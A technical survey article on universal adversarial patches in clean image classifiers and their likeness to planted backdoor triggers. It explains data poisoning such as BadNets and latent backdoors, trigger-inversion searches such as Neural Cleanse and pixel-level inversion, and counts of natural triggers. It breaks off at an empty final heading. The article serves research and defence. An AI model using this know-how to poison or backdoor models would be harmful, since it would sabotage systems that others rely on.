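# Universal adversarial patches in clean image classifiers and their likeness to backdoor triggers

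## What universal patches and backdoor triggers are

A universal adversarial patch is a small, fixed image that makes an image classifier mislabel almost any photograph it is pasted onto. It exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. A backdoor trigger has the same effect on a classifier that someone has sabotaged beforehand. Research on the two overlaps because clean classifiers, which nobody has tampered with, often respond to some patterns much as a sabotaged classifier responds to its trigger, by giving most images one particular label regardless of what they show.

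An image classifier takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the model's answer. Research in this area often uses two image collections, CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs and ten labels such as cat, bird and airplane, and ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 labels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, holds 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is small when the correct labels get high scores. A clean model is one trained on untampered data with an untampered procedure.

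### Two ways of adding a pattern

Let x be an image. One way to disturb it is to add a second array v of the same dimensions, so that the model receives x + v. For the disturbance to be faint, v has to stay within a bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single v that meets two conditions at once:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

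Here k(x) is the model's output for x, ξ is the maximum size of v, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. A v that meets these limits is a universal perturbation. "Universal" means that the same v is applied to every image, whereas an ordinary adversarial example must be computed separately for each one.

A patch covers part of the picture instead of adding to it. With d for the pattern and m for a mask that marks where the pattern goes, the altered image is

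x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. A universal patch has a mask that is 1 in one small region and 0 elsewhere. Values in between blend the two pictures. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give the example of Blend, a standard backdoor attack that in effect sets m to the same small value α over the whole image. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, no value then moves by more than α, so the mask formula covers some faint patterns as well as patches.

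The size of a pattern depends on how one measures it, and three measures are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

A patch and a faint pattern can be equal by one measure and far apart by the others, as a worked example shows.

| Pattern on a 224 × 224 colour image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
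|---|---|---|---|
| 22 × 22 patch, every value in it changed by 100 | 484 pixels (1%) | about 3,810 | 100 |
| Faint pattern, every value changed by 10 | 50,176 pixels (100%) | about 3,880 | 10 |

Trigger size normally means the share of pixels replaced for patches, and the L2 or L-infinity norm for faint patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues capped their perturbations at an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10. The ImageNet images averaged about 50,000 and 250 on those measures, so the patterns were almost invisible.

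### Fooling rate and attack success rate

The fooling rate is the probability in the second condition above, measured on a test set as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is applied. It is an untargeted measure, so any change from the model's original label counts, even if that label was wrong. The attack success rate is the share of images with the pattern that the model assigns to one chosen label, called the target label.

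A pattern can have a high fooling rate without moving the images to one label. Take a model with ten labels and a test set of 1,000 images, 100 per label, all of which the model classifies correctly. Pattern A makes the model label every cat a dog, every dog a horse, and so on, with the last label changing to cat. Its fooling rate is 100%, but the model still assigns each label to exactly 100 images, so the attack success rate for any target is 10%, the same as with no pattern. Pattern B makes the model label every image "bird". Its fooling rate is only 90%, because the model already labelled 100 of the images "bird", but its attack success rate for that label is 100%, so B, unlike A, behaves like a backdoor trigger. Real universal perturbations fall somewhere between the two. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set no target, but most of the fooled images still ended up under a handful of labels.

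The success rate in this example depends on whether the birds are counted. Suppose a weaker pattern moves 600 of the 900 other images to "bird" and leaves the birds classified as birds. Its success rate is 70% over the whole test set and 67% without the birds. A pattern that does nothing scores 10% with the birds and zero without them. With 1,000 labels of equal size, the gap is at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice matters for CIFAR-10 but hardly at all for ImageNet. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched clean models for trigger-like patterns and divided by the whole test set. Some of their CIFAR-10 rates reach 100%, which is possible only if images already in the target class count as successes.

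A label-specific trigger needs to work on only one source class. For example, it might make a classifier label cats as birds but still label trucks correctly. Its success rate is calculated only over images of the source class. Changing the label of one class is easier than changing the labels of all classes, so a 90% success rate is a weaker result for a label-specific trigger than for a universal one.

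### How poisoning plants a trigger

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) describes the steps of BadNets, the attack that most later ones build on. The attacker picks a target label and a pattern, such as a yellow square in the corner, then stamps the pattern onto a random subset of the training images and changes their labels to the target. Training then proceeds as usual on the mixture of clean and stamped images. If 500 of 50,000 images carry the square, the poisoned fraction is 1%.

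The stamped images have varied content and share only the square and the label, so training can most easily lower the loss on them by associating the square with the label. The model learns the trigger "as a strong feature of the target class" (*DeBackdoor*, 2025). Because the rest of the data is correctly labeled, accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes, and testing on them doesn't alert the owner to the backdoor.

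Attackers can also plant backdoors in other ways. In clean-label poisoning, as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it, the attacker alters images but keeps their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistakes. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) tampered with the code that computes the loss, which let them plant a backdoor without seeing the training data or the resulting model. A pattern that an attacker has taught a model to link to a chosen label is an injected trigger, whichever method the attacker used.

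### How a planted pattern differs from one found in a clean model

A strong universal patch on a clean model may look just like an injected trigger on a poisoned one to someone who can only submit images and read the predicted labels. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) suggest that one may view the universal patch as a "ghost" backdoor. It has the effect of a backdoor but is an intrinsic property of the network, present whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

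The main difference in principle is who decides what the pattern looks like. An attacker who poisons the data can use a logo, a sticker or a pair of black-framed glasses, because training will teach the model whatever link the data contain. An attacker facing a clean model has to use an optimisation procedure to find a pattern the weights already respond to. The difference is less sharp in practice, because attackers who could choose the pattern freely sometimes use the model to design it. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier attack whose triggers are computed to excite particular neurons, and in their own attack they fix the trigger's position and shape but calculate its colours from the model.

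Gao and colleagues add that injected triggers usually succeed much more often than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants a specific label. They were generalising about the attacks known in 2020, and the definitions don't guarantee this difference. The case for a difference in size is clearer, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model.

An injected trigger should also do nothing to a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov build this into their description of the usual pixel-pattern backdoor: the poisoned model gives the attacker's label on a stamped image, while the normal model goes on giving the correct one. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, turn the requirement into an inequality. Let p₀ be the share of ordinary images that a clean model already assigns to the target label. They call a trigger weak if, for that clean model,

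P[k(x with the trigger) = target] ≤ p₀ + ε

with ε a small tolerance, for example at most 0.1. On a balanced ten-label test set p₀ is about 10%, so a weak trigger may lift the target's share to 20% and no further.

Many published triggers would not pass this test. Wang and Zhao study attacks on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They argue that several of these attacks use triggers so similar to universal perturbations that the pattern alone accounts for most of their success, and they call it "debatable" whether such attacks are backdoor attacks at all. If a pattern already sends 80% of images to the target class in a clean model, a 95% success rate in the poisoned model is weak evidence that the poisoning achieved much.

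Some backdoors also differ from universal patches in secrecy. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring weakness, whereas their planted backdoors work only for the holder of a secret key. In one of their constructions, which uses digital signatures, even an outsider who has seen the backdoor used cannot produce a new input that triggers it. By contrast, anyone who has seen a sticker can copy it.

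A universal perturbation exploits a natural weakness in the model, so the attacker has to change only the image. A pixel-pattern backdoor requires changing both the model and the image, which is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such backdoors "strictly inferior" for the attacker.

### Whether an unplanted pattern is a backdoor

Tao and colleagues took the step of dropping the attacker from the definition. For them a model f has a backdoor vulnerability if some transformation g, which may be the pasting of a patch, meets four conditions:

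1. The model is accurate: its expected loss on ordinary images, E[L(f(x), y)], is small.
2. The weakness is exploitable: an image with the trigger gets the intended target label.
3. The trigger is uniform: the same g works on most images of the source class, or of all classes for a universal trigger.
4. Human perception is unchanged: a person would give the picture the same label with the trigger as without it.

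A single inequality expresses conditions 2 and 3 by requiring that E[L(f(g(x)), target)], averaged over the source images, be small. The uniformity condition excludes ordinary adversarial examples, which need a different change for each image. The perception condition allows visible changes as long as people can still recognize the subject, as with a yellow square on a photograph of a dog.

An optimisation can't compute how a person would react, so Tao and colleagues replace the fourth condition with a limit on size, such as a small L0 for patches. In their experiments, a pattern qualifies if it is no larger than the injected trigger of the same type. This limit works well enough for a small patch but is much less convincing for the "composite" trigger. That trigger covers half the picture with material from an image of another class, so a person might well change their answer too. Tao and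 colleagues find it unsurprising that it flips the model's label.

They call a pattern that meets the conditions in a clean model an inherent backdoor. The study's 2022 preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Wang and colleagues, used the term "natural backdoor". "Natural trigger" is a convenient name for the pattern itself.

Most definitions of a backdoor in the field require someone to plant it, which makes "natural backdoor", a term for a weakness nobody planted, close to a contradiction. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes backdooring as a technique to "deliberately train" a model to output wrong labels, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, classes backdoors as training-time attacks. *CUBA* (2025) distinguishes backdoor attacks from universal perturbations because only backdoor attacks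 permanently alter the model's parameters.

Tao and colleagues answer with an analogy to software, where a vulnerability is equally dangerous whether it comes from a saboteur or a programmer's mistake. The analogy supports their claim about danger better than it supports their use of the word "backdoor", because programmers use "vulnerability" for both kinds of flaw but generally keep "backdoor" for the deliberate kind.

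Still, the wide sense was already present in the field's tools. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, computes for each label a small patch that makes the model assign that label to images, and reports a backdoor if one label's patch is suspiciously small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that this amounts to generating adversarial patches and interpreting the small ones as triggers. The procedure does not depend on how the model came to respond to the patch. Abad and colleagues' formal definition of a trigger likewise requires only a small change to the image and a high probability of the target label, although their paper deals only with planted backdoors.

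The dispute matters most when a scanner flags a clean model. Under the wide definition, the scanner has found a real weakness, but under the narrow one, the alarm wrongly implicates whoever trained the model. The terms "injected trigger" and "natural trigger" separate a pattern's origin from its effect, so they can be used without settling the dispute.

Yao and colleagues introduced the term "latent backdoor" for a planted attack, not a natural trigger. The backdoor is hidden in a pre-trained "teacher" model that other people download and adapt. The attacker retrains the teacher to recognise a target class, such as one politician's face, and then adjusts the weights so that any image with the trigger produces the same internal features as that face. Finally, the attacker removes the politician from the list of labels, so the trigger has no label to activate in the teacher. When a user adds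 the politician as a label and fine-tunes only the last layers, the user's own training links the trigger to that label. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) also studies backdoors that fine-tuning activates, in pre-trained vision encoders. Abad and colleagues use "latent" differently, for the region of a poisoned model's internal features that still leads to the target label after a defence has neutralised the known trigger.

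## How a universal trigger is found in a clean model

Searching a clean model for a natural trigger resembles training it, except that the search adjusts the pixels of a pattern and keeps the weights fixed. The adjustments lower the loss for one chosen label, whatever the images show. Researchers call this trigger inversion. The search requires a copy of the model because the calculation uses the model's weights. It also requires a small set of ordinary images, but not the training data.

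### The steps of the search

1. Choose a target label, such as "kangaroo".
2. Collect clean images. Tao and colleagues used 300 for most searches on ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models. The images come from all classes for a universal trigger and from the source class alone for a label-specific one.
3. Fill the mask m and the pattern d with random values.
4. Apply them to the images, run the model, and average the loss for the target label.
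5. Add a penalty that grows with the size of the pattern.
6. Calculate how the total would change with each value in m and d, and move every value a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, often for hundreds of rounds.
8. Apply the finished pattern to images that played no part in the search, and count how many receive the target label.

Averaging over many images makes the result universal. A change to the pattern that helps on one photograph but hurts on most others raises the average loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. The final test is necessary because a mask and a pattern for a 224 × 224 colour image together have 200,704 adjustable values. With only a few hundred images, the search can easily find a pattern that works on those images but few others.

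### The Neural Cleanse objective

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, set out the formula on which most later searches build:

minimise over m and d:  L(f(x'), t) + λ·‖m‖₁  for x in X

Here x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d is the image with the pattern on it, f(x') is the model's output, t is the target label and X is the set of clean images. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term is a weight λ times the sum of the mask values.

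The mask has one value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels. The values can be fractions between 0 and 1, because gradient descent works by small steps and can't switch a pixel on or off all at once. The sum of the mask therefore may not equal the number of pixels it changes. A mask with 500 pixels at full strength and one with 10,000 pixels at a strength of 0.05 both add up to 500.

The weight λ controls the trade-off between the pattern's size and its success. If λ is 0.001, removing 100 full-strength pixels from the mask reduces the size penalty by 0.1, so the removal lowers the total loss only if the average classification loss rises by less than 0.1. If λ is 0.01, the same removal reduces the penalty by 1, so a smaller pattern can lower the total loss even if it is much less successful.

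No single λ suits every model and label, so Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search to keep the model classifying more than 99% of the clean images as the target label. They raise λ to shrink the pattern while the success rate holds, and lower it to let the pattern grow again when the rate drops. They found that their detection results depended little on the exact threshold. They also noticed that the search reaches an approximate solution within the first few iterations, and that most of the remaining ones only fine-tune it.

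### A limit on size instead of a price

Tao and colleagues kept the first term, which they call the exploitation loss, but changed the penalty. Their total is

E[L(f(g(x)), t)] + λ·k·(distance / β)^b,  with b > 1

where g(x) is the image with the trigger, "distance" measures how far g(x) lies from x, β is the largest distance allowed, and k sets the scale. The exponent makes the penalty negligible for small patterns and steep near the limit. If k is 1 and b is 10, for instance, a pattern at half the limit costs 0.001, one at 90% of the limit costs 0.35, and one that exceeds the limit by half costs about 58.

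Because of this difference, the sizes that the two methods report mean different things. The Neural Cleanse penalty falls by the same amount for each unit removed from the mask, so the search keeps shrinking the pattern, and its final size estimates the smallest that works. The bound loss barely falls when a pattern that already fits shrinks further. If the limit is 4.6% of the image and the search ends at 4%, a far smaller pattern may work equally well.

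A bound loss can also use any measure of distance, so the same framework can cover triggers that are not patches. Tao and colleagues describe four versions in the 2022 preprint. Two use an encoder, a network that converts an image into internal features, and a decoder that converts the features back into an image. The search adjusts one layer between the encoder and the decoder.

| Type of trigger | How the search alters the image | Distance kept under the limit |
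|---|---|---|
| Patch | mask formula | number of pixels in the mask |
| Blended overlay | mask formula | largest value in the mask |
| Slight warp or hidden noise | encoder, adjustable layer, decoder | L2 change in the pixels |
| Change of style, such as a photo filter | encoder, adjustable layer, decoder | L2 change in the features |

### The original universal-perturbation algorithm

The procedure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for their universal perturbations has no target label, no mask and no averaged loss. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time. If v already changes the model's answer for an image xᵢ, the procedure skips that image. Otherwise it computes the shortest extra step that would carry the image across a boundary into some other label:

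Δvᵢ = the r with the smallest ‖r‖₂ such that k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ)

It then adds the step to the pattern and brings the sum back within the size limit ξ:

v ← P(v + Δvᵢ)

P replaces its input with the nearest pattern within the limit. If every value must lie between −10 and 10, P lowers values above 10 to 10 and raises those below −10 to −10. After the last image, the procedure begins another pass, and it stops once the fooling rate on the search images reaches 1 − δ.

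Each step makes the smallest change that alters one image's current label, regardless of what the new label is. The handful of dominant labels therefore resulted from the model, not from a choice of target. The procedure accepts the first v that satisfies both conditions, which may not be the smallest possible.

The idea also works with a target. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, a 2022 paper by several of the researchers behind the inherent-backdoor study, minimised the average of

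min{L(f(xᵢ + v), t), c}

over the search images, with every value of v inside a fixed bound. The cap c prevents a single image with a very high loss from dominating the average. They ran this search on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier for every pair of source and target classes, with a bound of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The resulting faint patterns succeeded on 68% of test images on average. When the researchers kept only the strongest few dozen pixels of each pattern, as many as a patch-like trigger for the same pair would change, the average fell to 1%. The effect of a faint pattern is thus spread over the whole image, and cropping it does not produce a patch.

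### Patches that survive being moved

In all these searches each pixel of the pattern has a fixed place in the image. An attacker with a printed sticker cannot count on that, because the sticker may appear anywhere in the photograph and at any size. The remedy is to fix the shape of the patch and paste it at a random position, scale and angle in every round of the search. The quantity to minimise becomes

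E over images x and placements τ of L(f(x with the patch placed by τ), t)

so the average now runs over placements as well as images. A patch optimised for one spot can depend on exactly how its pixels line up with the model's input grid, and a small shift may then ruin it. Under random placement, a detail that lowers the loss in one position and raises it in most others brings no gain on average. What remains is detail that lowers the loss over most of the range. The size penalty becomes unnecessary, because the searcher has fixed the size in advance.

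Tao, Shen and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea on an ImageNet model, with triggers meant to turn turtles into other animals. Most patterns from an ordinary Neural Cleanse search stopped working when the researchers rescaled the stamped image to 96% or rotated it by 2°. They then added random rescaling of 1% and rotation of 1° to the search. The new Neural Cleanse pattern for "kangaroo" worked somewhat beyond that range, succeeding on 52% of turtles at 96% scale and 38% at 2°, but on none at 88% scale. The researchers kept the range narrow because a wider one would have required larger triggers.

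This experiment transformed the whole stamped image rather than moving the patch within it, so it supports the reasoning about random placement only indirectly.

### Pixel-level inversion

The main contribution of Tao, Shen and colleagues was a way around a weakness in the Neural Cleanse formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern, so the best value for either depends on the current value of the other. They argue that this coupling traps the search in local optima, where every small change raises the total even though a much better pattern exists elsewhere.

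The researchers' example is a trigger that makes a clean CIFAR-10 classifier label planes as dogs. Over ten Neural Cleanse runs, a large share of the mask values ended up between 0 and 0.1. The resulting trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and succeeded on 66% of planes. The success rate began to drop quickly once the researchers had trimmed the trigger to about 150 pixels, so the faint changes did contribute to its success.

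Pixel-level inversion drops the mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two variables, p for an increase and n for a decrease:

x' = clip(x + 255·s(p) − 255·s(n)),  with s(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1)

The function s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 255. The penalty adds up s(p/10) and s(n/10) over all pixels, using only the largest value across the three colour channels for each term, so it roughly counts the changed pixels.

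The flat ends make the patterns small. When a variable is far to the left, its pixel stays unchanged, even if the variable moves slightly. When it is far to the right, the pxel value changes by the full amount, to 255 or 0, whatever it was before. Most pixels can therefore end up either unchanged or fully changed, rather than faintly changed. A single curve running from full decrease to full increase would not have this effect, because "no change" would lie at its steepest point, where even small steps alter the pixel and the search cannot settle.

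Tao, Shen and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the method and doing ten random runs of the plane-to-dog search for each version. The full method changed 39 pixels on average and succeeded on 80% of planes. The version with one variable for both directions changed all 1,024 pixels. The version with two variables but no tanh in the penalty changed 46.

The new method outperforms Neural Cleanse, but the size of the advantage depends on the measure. On ImageNet, the Neural Cleanse triggers changed more than 25,000 pixels and the new ones between 400 and 1,600. Counting pixels favours the new method, however, because it minimises the pixel count, while Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask. Averaged over all class pairs of a CIFAR-10 model, that sum was 53 for Neural Cleanse, compared with 44 pixels for the new method. Success rates are a fairer comparison. On unseen CIFAR-10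 images, the new triggers averaged 78% and the untrimmed Neural Cleanse triggers 66%.

### Why a scanner returns natural triggers

Neural Cleanse scans a suspect model with the objective given above, so it finds both natural and injected triggers. To pick out the injected ones, it takes the distance between each trigger's size and the median size, and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A label counts as infected if its trigger is unusually small and the resulting score is above 2.

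On a clean ten-label model, the first stage still produces ten patterns, and any that works is a natural trigger. The clean models in Wang and colleagues' tests passed because no label's pattern was unusually small compared with the others. A model in which every label has a tiny trigger would also pass, so passing does not show that a model has no small patterns.

Wang and colleagues found that the scan also flagged unattacked labels in two of their backdoored models, 23 of 1,283 in a face recogniser and one in another model. They regard these alarms as useful warnings because the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the rest. But they treat universal perturbations in clean models as a different threat, outside the scope of their defence. Tao and colleagues instead ran existing scanners on clean models to collect natural triggers.

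A scanner can correctly flag a backdoored model without recovering the attacker's pattern. In one face recogniser, the planted trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but Neural Cleanse returned a pattern with a mask sum of 311 in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which tied the trigger to particular neurons and, as a side effect, made the model respond to a wider range of patterns. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) warn that plain inversion can produce transformations that are not specific to the planted backdoor, so they add a constraint on the model's internal activations.

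Tao, Shen and colleagues could replace the S-curve in the image formula with simple clipping when they searched clean models, which saved time without reducing quality. They had to keep the S-curve for poisoned models. They speculate that poisoning makes a model's behaviour more non-linear, which makes the search harder.

### Limits of the search

Anyone can confirm a universal trigger by applying the pattern to new images and counting how often it works, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no trigger exists. Tao, Shen and colleagues searched one clean ImageNet model for a turtle-to-kangaroo trigger using four methods, including an adaptation of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally computes a separate change for each image.

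| Method | Pixels changed | Success on unseen turtles | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Carlini–Wagner attack | 2,165 | 0% | 1,080 |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 50,173 | 2% | 23 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26,583 | 28% | 9 |
| Pixel-level inversion | 822 | 70% | 4 |

Someone who had tried only the first two would have concluded that the model had no such trigger. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so the percentages are rough, but 35 turtles out of 50 is clearly different from none or one.

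The table also shows that a pattern computed from too few images can work poorly on new ones. Each search used 50 images. The Neural Cleanse search aimed for 90% success on them, but its pattern succeeded on only 28% of new images. Success on unseen images generally improved when the researchers doubled the number to 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that using more images helped. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a perturbation computed from 500 images fooled just over 30% of the validation set, and one computed from 10,000 fooled about 80%.

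The result of the search also depends on chance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five different perturbations for the same network by shuffling the order of the images. The normalised inner product between any two, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. To measure how far apart two classes are, Tao, Shen and colleagues run a search three times and keep the smallest result, which allows for random starting points.

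Each run of the search also returns only one pattern, even if several exist. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label in a traffic-sign classifier, each at a different position, and one run of their method found only one of them. A clean model could likewise have several natural triggers for the same label.

Some targets are much easier to reach than others. In the clean CIFAR-10 classifier, pixel-level inversion needed 22 pixels to turn cats into dogs and 75 to turn cars into ships. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of labels, and at about four minutes a pair, a complete search would take roughly eight years on the machine that Tao, Shen and colleagues used. Researchers therefore test only a sample. In their universal searches, Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels per model and reported the highest success rate. Their figures therefore describe the most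 vulnerable label in a small sample, and a low figure doesn't show that the untested labels are resistant.

A search can find only the kinds of pattern that its formula and size limit allow. The mask formula with a fixed m and d describes static patterns. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that it cannot express an image filter or a warp, whose effect on each pixel depends on the picture. The number of patches found also depends on the search method. On the same collection of clean models, Tao and colleagues found 24 natural triggers with Neural Cleanse and 65 with a pixel-level scanner.

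## How many clean models contain one, and how large it is

Every image classifier has a natural trigger if the pattern is allowed to be large enough. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of covering 80% of a photograph with a picture from the target class. The model will very likely predict that class, and the covering picture then counts as a natural trigger. A count of vulnerable models therefore needs a cutoff for the pattern's size and another for its success rate, and loosening either raises the count.

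### A survey of downloaded models

Tao and colleagues made the broadest count, using models that other people had trained. They drew 20 at random from the 36 normally trained ImageNet classifiers on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and another 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers in two popular code repositories. They published the random seed, which makes it unlikely that they picked weak models on purpose. The 40 models have 34 different architectures but were trained on only two datasets, so they are not 40 independent cases. All are convolutional networks, from AlexNet (2012) to RepVGG (2021). The sample has no vision transformers, a newer design, so its results describe an older generation of classifiers.

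Tao and colleagues took the forms of the patterns from eleven published backdoor attacks on image models. For each attack, they searched the clean models for a pattern that alters images in the same way and is no larger than the attacker's own trigger. They tried five or six random target labels per model for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones.

In two of the eleven kinds, "dynamic" and "input-aware", a fixed function computes a new pattern for every image. The search has to train that function, so it used 2,000 images for ImageNet models and 5,000 for CIFAR-10 models instead of a few hundred. These two kinds fall outside the definition of a universal patch, although they count towards the survey's total.

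In the 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues first checked the searches on models with planted backdoors, whose triggers they knew. The recovered patterns worked well and resembled the planted ones, except for the composite trigger and the hidden noise. For those two, the search found patterns that looked different but still had very high success rates.

The table below gives the results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Its first three columns come from the 2024 paper and the last from the preprint.

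| Kind of trigger | Average success, universal | Lowest and highest model | Average success, label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89%, 95.54% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic (place and pattern vary) | 83.58% | 59.10%, 97.96% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware (shape varies too) | 57.73% | 37.46%, 82.08% | 46.99% |
| Composite (half of another picture) | 99.95% | 99.86%, 100% | 99.96% |
| Slight warp | 31.50% | 18.90%, 46.38% | 44.50% |
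| Hidden noise | 95.53% | 73.45%, 99.60% | 91.22% |
| Blended overlay | 86.39% | 61.34%, 99.91% | 94.67% |
| Reflection, as in glass | 79.72% | 60.47%, 91.89% | 83.92% |
| Faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32%, 86.31% | 73.45% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% | 29.51%, 94.41% | 81.20% |
| Sunrise-like style | 89.78% | 74.12%, 98.08% | 96.64% |

One number in the last column, the average for label-specific photo filters, differs from the preprint. The preprint gives 68.31%, but 19 of the 20 models in its table score higher, and the mean of all 20 is 81.20%.

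The universal rates count images already in the target class as successes. If all those images keep their label, leaving them out lowers the average for patches only slightly, from 88.31% to about 87%, but lowers the average for the warp from 31.50% to about 24%.

Patches did well on every model, with rates ranging from 75.89% on an Inception-v3 network to 95.54% on a small VGG network. The warp was the clear failure, and Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no natural triggers of this type. They attribute this to the original attack twisting lines in a very specific way that does not occur in real pictures, but they did not test this explanation. A poor search could also produce low rates, but this is less likely because the searches had recovered planted triggers in the earlier check.

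Patches gave similar results on ImageNet, where almost all universal patches had success rates above 80%. Patches whose position changed from image to image did worse, and hidden noise often reached very high success rates. The search for a universal style change failed on some ImageNet models.

Tao and colleagues also tried a kind of pattern that none of the eleven attacks uses. They limited how much an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves, could change, rather than how much its pixels could. For one target label, the universal version of these patterns succeeded on 89.40% of images on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The label-specific version was less dependable, because the search found no working pattern for two of the five pairs of classes. Still, the universal version's success suggests that the eleven kinds in the table are not a complete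 list.

The survey also covered 14 language models that classify film reviews or news articles. Each had a natural trigger of at most ten words with a success rate above 80%. One review classifier had a one-word trigger with a success rate of 84.78%.

### What the total of 315 counts

Tao and colleagues report 315 natural triggers in both versions of their study, but the preprint counts 56 models and the 2024 paper counts 54. The 54 are the 40 image classifiers and the 14 language models. The other two models in the preprint analyse compiled software. One detects whether two pieces of code are similar, and the other predicts function names. Both had natural triggers of five instructions, with success rates above 80%.

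The total number of natural triggers should have fallen by at least two when the researchers dropped these two models, because they state in the preprint that all 56 models have at least one. It stayed at 315, which suggests that the total had never included the two models.

The total of 315 triggers probably excludes the language models too. Both versions give it in a comparison with three scanners for image classifiers, and describe the triggers as covering "all the four classes". That fits a count of image triggers alone, because the study sorts image triggers into four classes and text triggers into three separate ones. However, the abstracts give the total for all the models, and neither version breaks it down by model or kind. The average is about eight triggers per model if they belong to the 40 image classifiers, or about six if they belong to all 54 models.

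It is also unclear how often a pattern had to work to count. Both versions give numerical size limits but describe the required success rate only as high. The cutoff makes a large difference. Of the 220 entries for universal triggers in the CIFAR-10 table, one for each model and kind of trigger, 118 reach 80% but only 84 reach 90%.

The three scanners found far fewer natural triggers in the same models. Neural Cleanse found 24, the pixel-level scanner found 65, and ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) found 53. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see which labels they promote, then computes a patch for the likely targets. Tao and colleagues present the contrast with 315 as a sign that their own search is more general. It is more general in that it covers eleven kinds of trigger, while the scanners found only patches. A fair comparison would need the number of patches among the 315, which Tao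 and colleagues do not give. If the 315 were split evenly over the eleven kinds, about 29 would be patches, fewer than ABS or the pixel-level scanner found. The real split is surely uneven, but the example shows that the totals reveal little about which method is better at finding patches.

Tao and colleagues tested a clean ImageNet model with a fourth method, which other researchers had designed to recover triggers from poisoned classifiers. The patterns it produced worked on only about 2% of images, too few to be usable. Because a search can miss triggers, any count of natural triggers within a given size limit is a lower bound.

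### Best targets and generous limits

The universal rates in the CIFAR-10 table are for each model's best target label. They are the right rates for deciding whether a model has a natural trigger, because one weak label is enough, but they overestimate the rate for a label chosen at random.

In the preprint, the best results for dynamic triggers on CIFAR-10 average 83.58%, but the median over the labels and pairs tried was around 70% for most models. Tao and colleagues write that label-specific patches generally succeeded less often than universal patches across the pairs they tried, yet the averages in their tables are 94.52% for label-specific patches and 88.31% for universal ones. Both can be true if the label-specific table also lists the best result for each model, since some pairs may be very easy and most of the others hard.

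Five or six targets cover at least half of CIFAR-10's 10 labels but only about half a percent of ImageNet's 1,000. The best result for a CIFAR-10 model is therefore probably close to the best that the same search could find for any label. An ImageNet model could easily have a label that is much easier to target among the 994 or more untested ones.

Some of the size limits are generous. The composite trigger may replace half the image, and the blended overlay may contribute up to a fifth of every pixel's value. That allows a change of up to 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, about five times the cap of 10 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for their almost invisible perturbations. The limits for local triggers are stricter. Tao and colleagues' examples of planted patch-like triggers cover 2.8% to 6.0% of the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, 6.0% is about the area of an 8 × 8 square.

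Under the loose limits, the composite trigger alone is enough to give every CIFAR-10 model at least one natural trigger. The claim that every model has one also largely holds for patches. With patches alone, all 20 CIFAR-10 models have a success rate above 75%, 17 are above 80%, and 11 are above 90%. The three models below 80% are the Inception-v3 network and two versions of MobileNet, a design for phones.

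### How large the patches are

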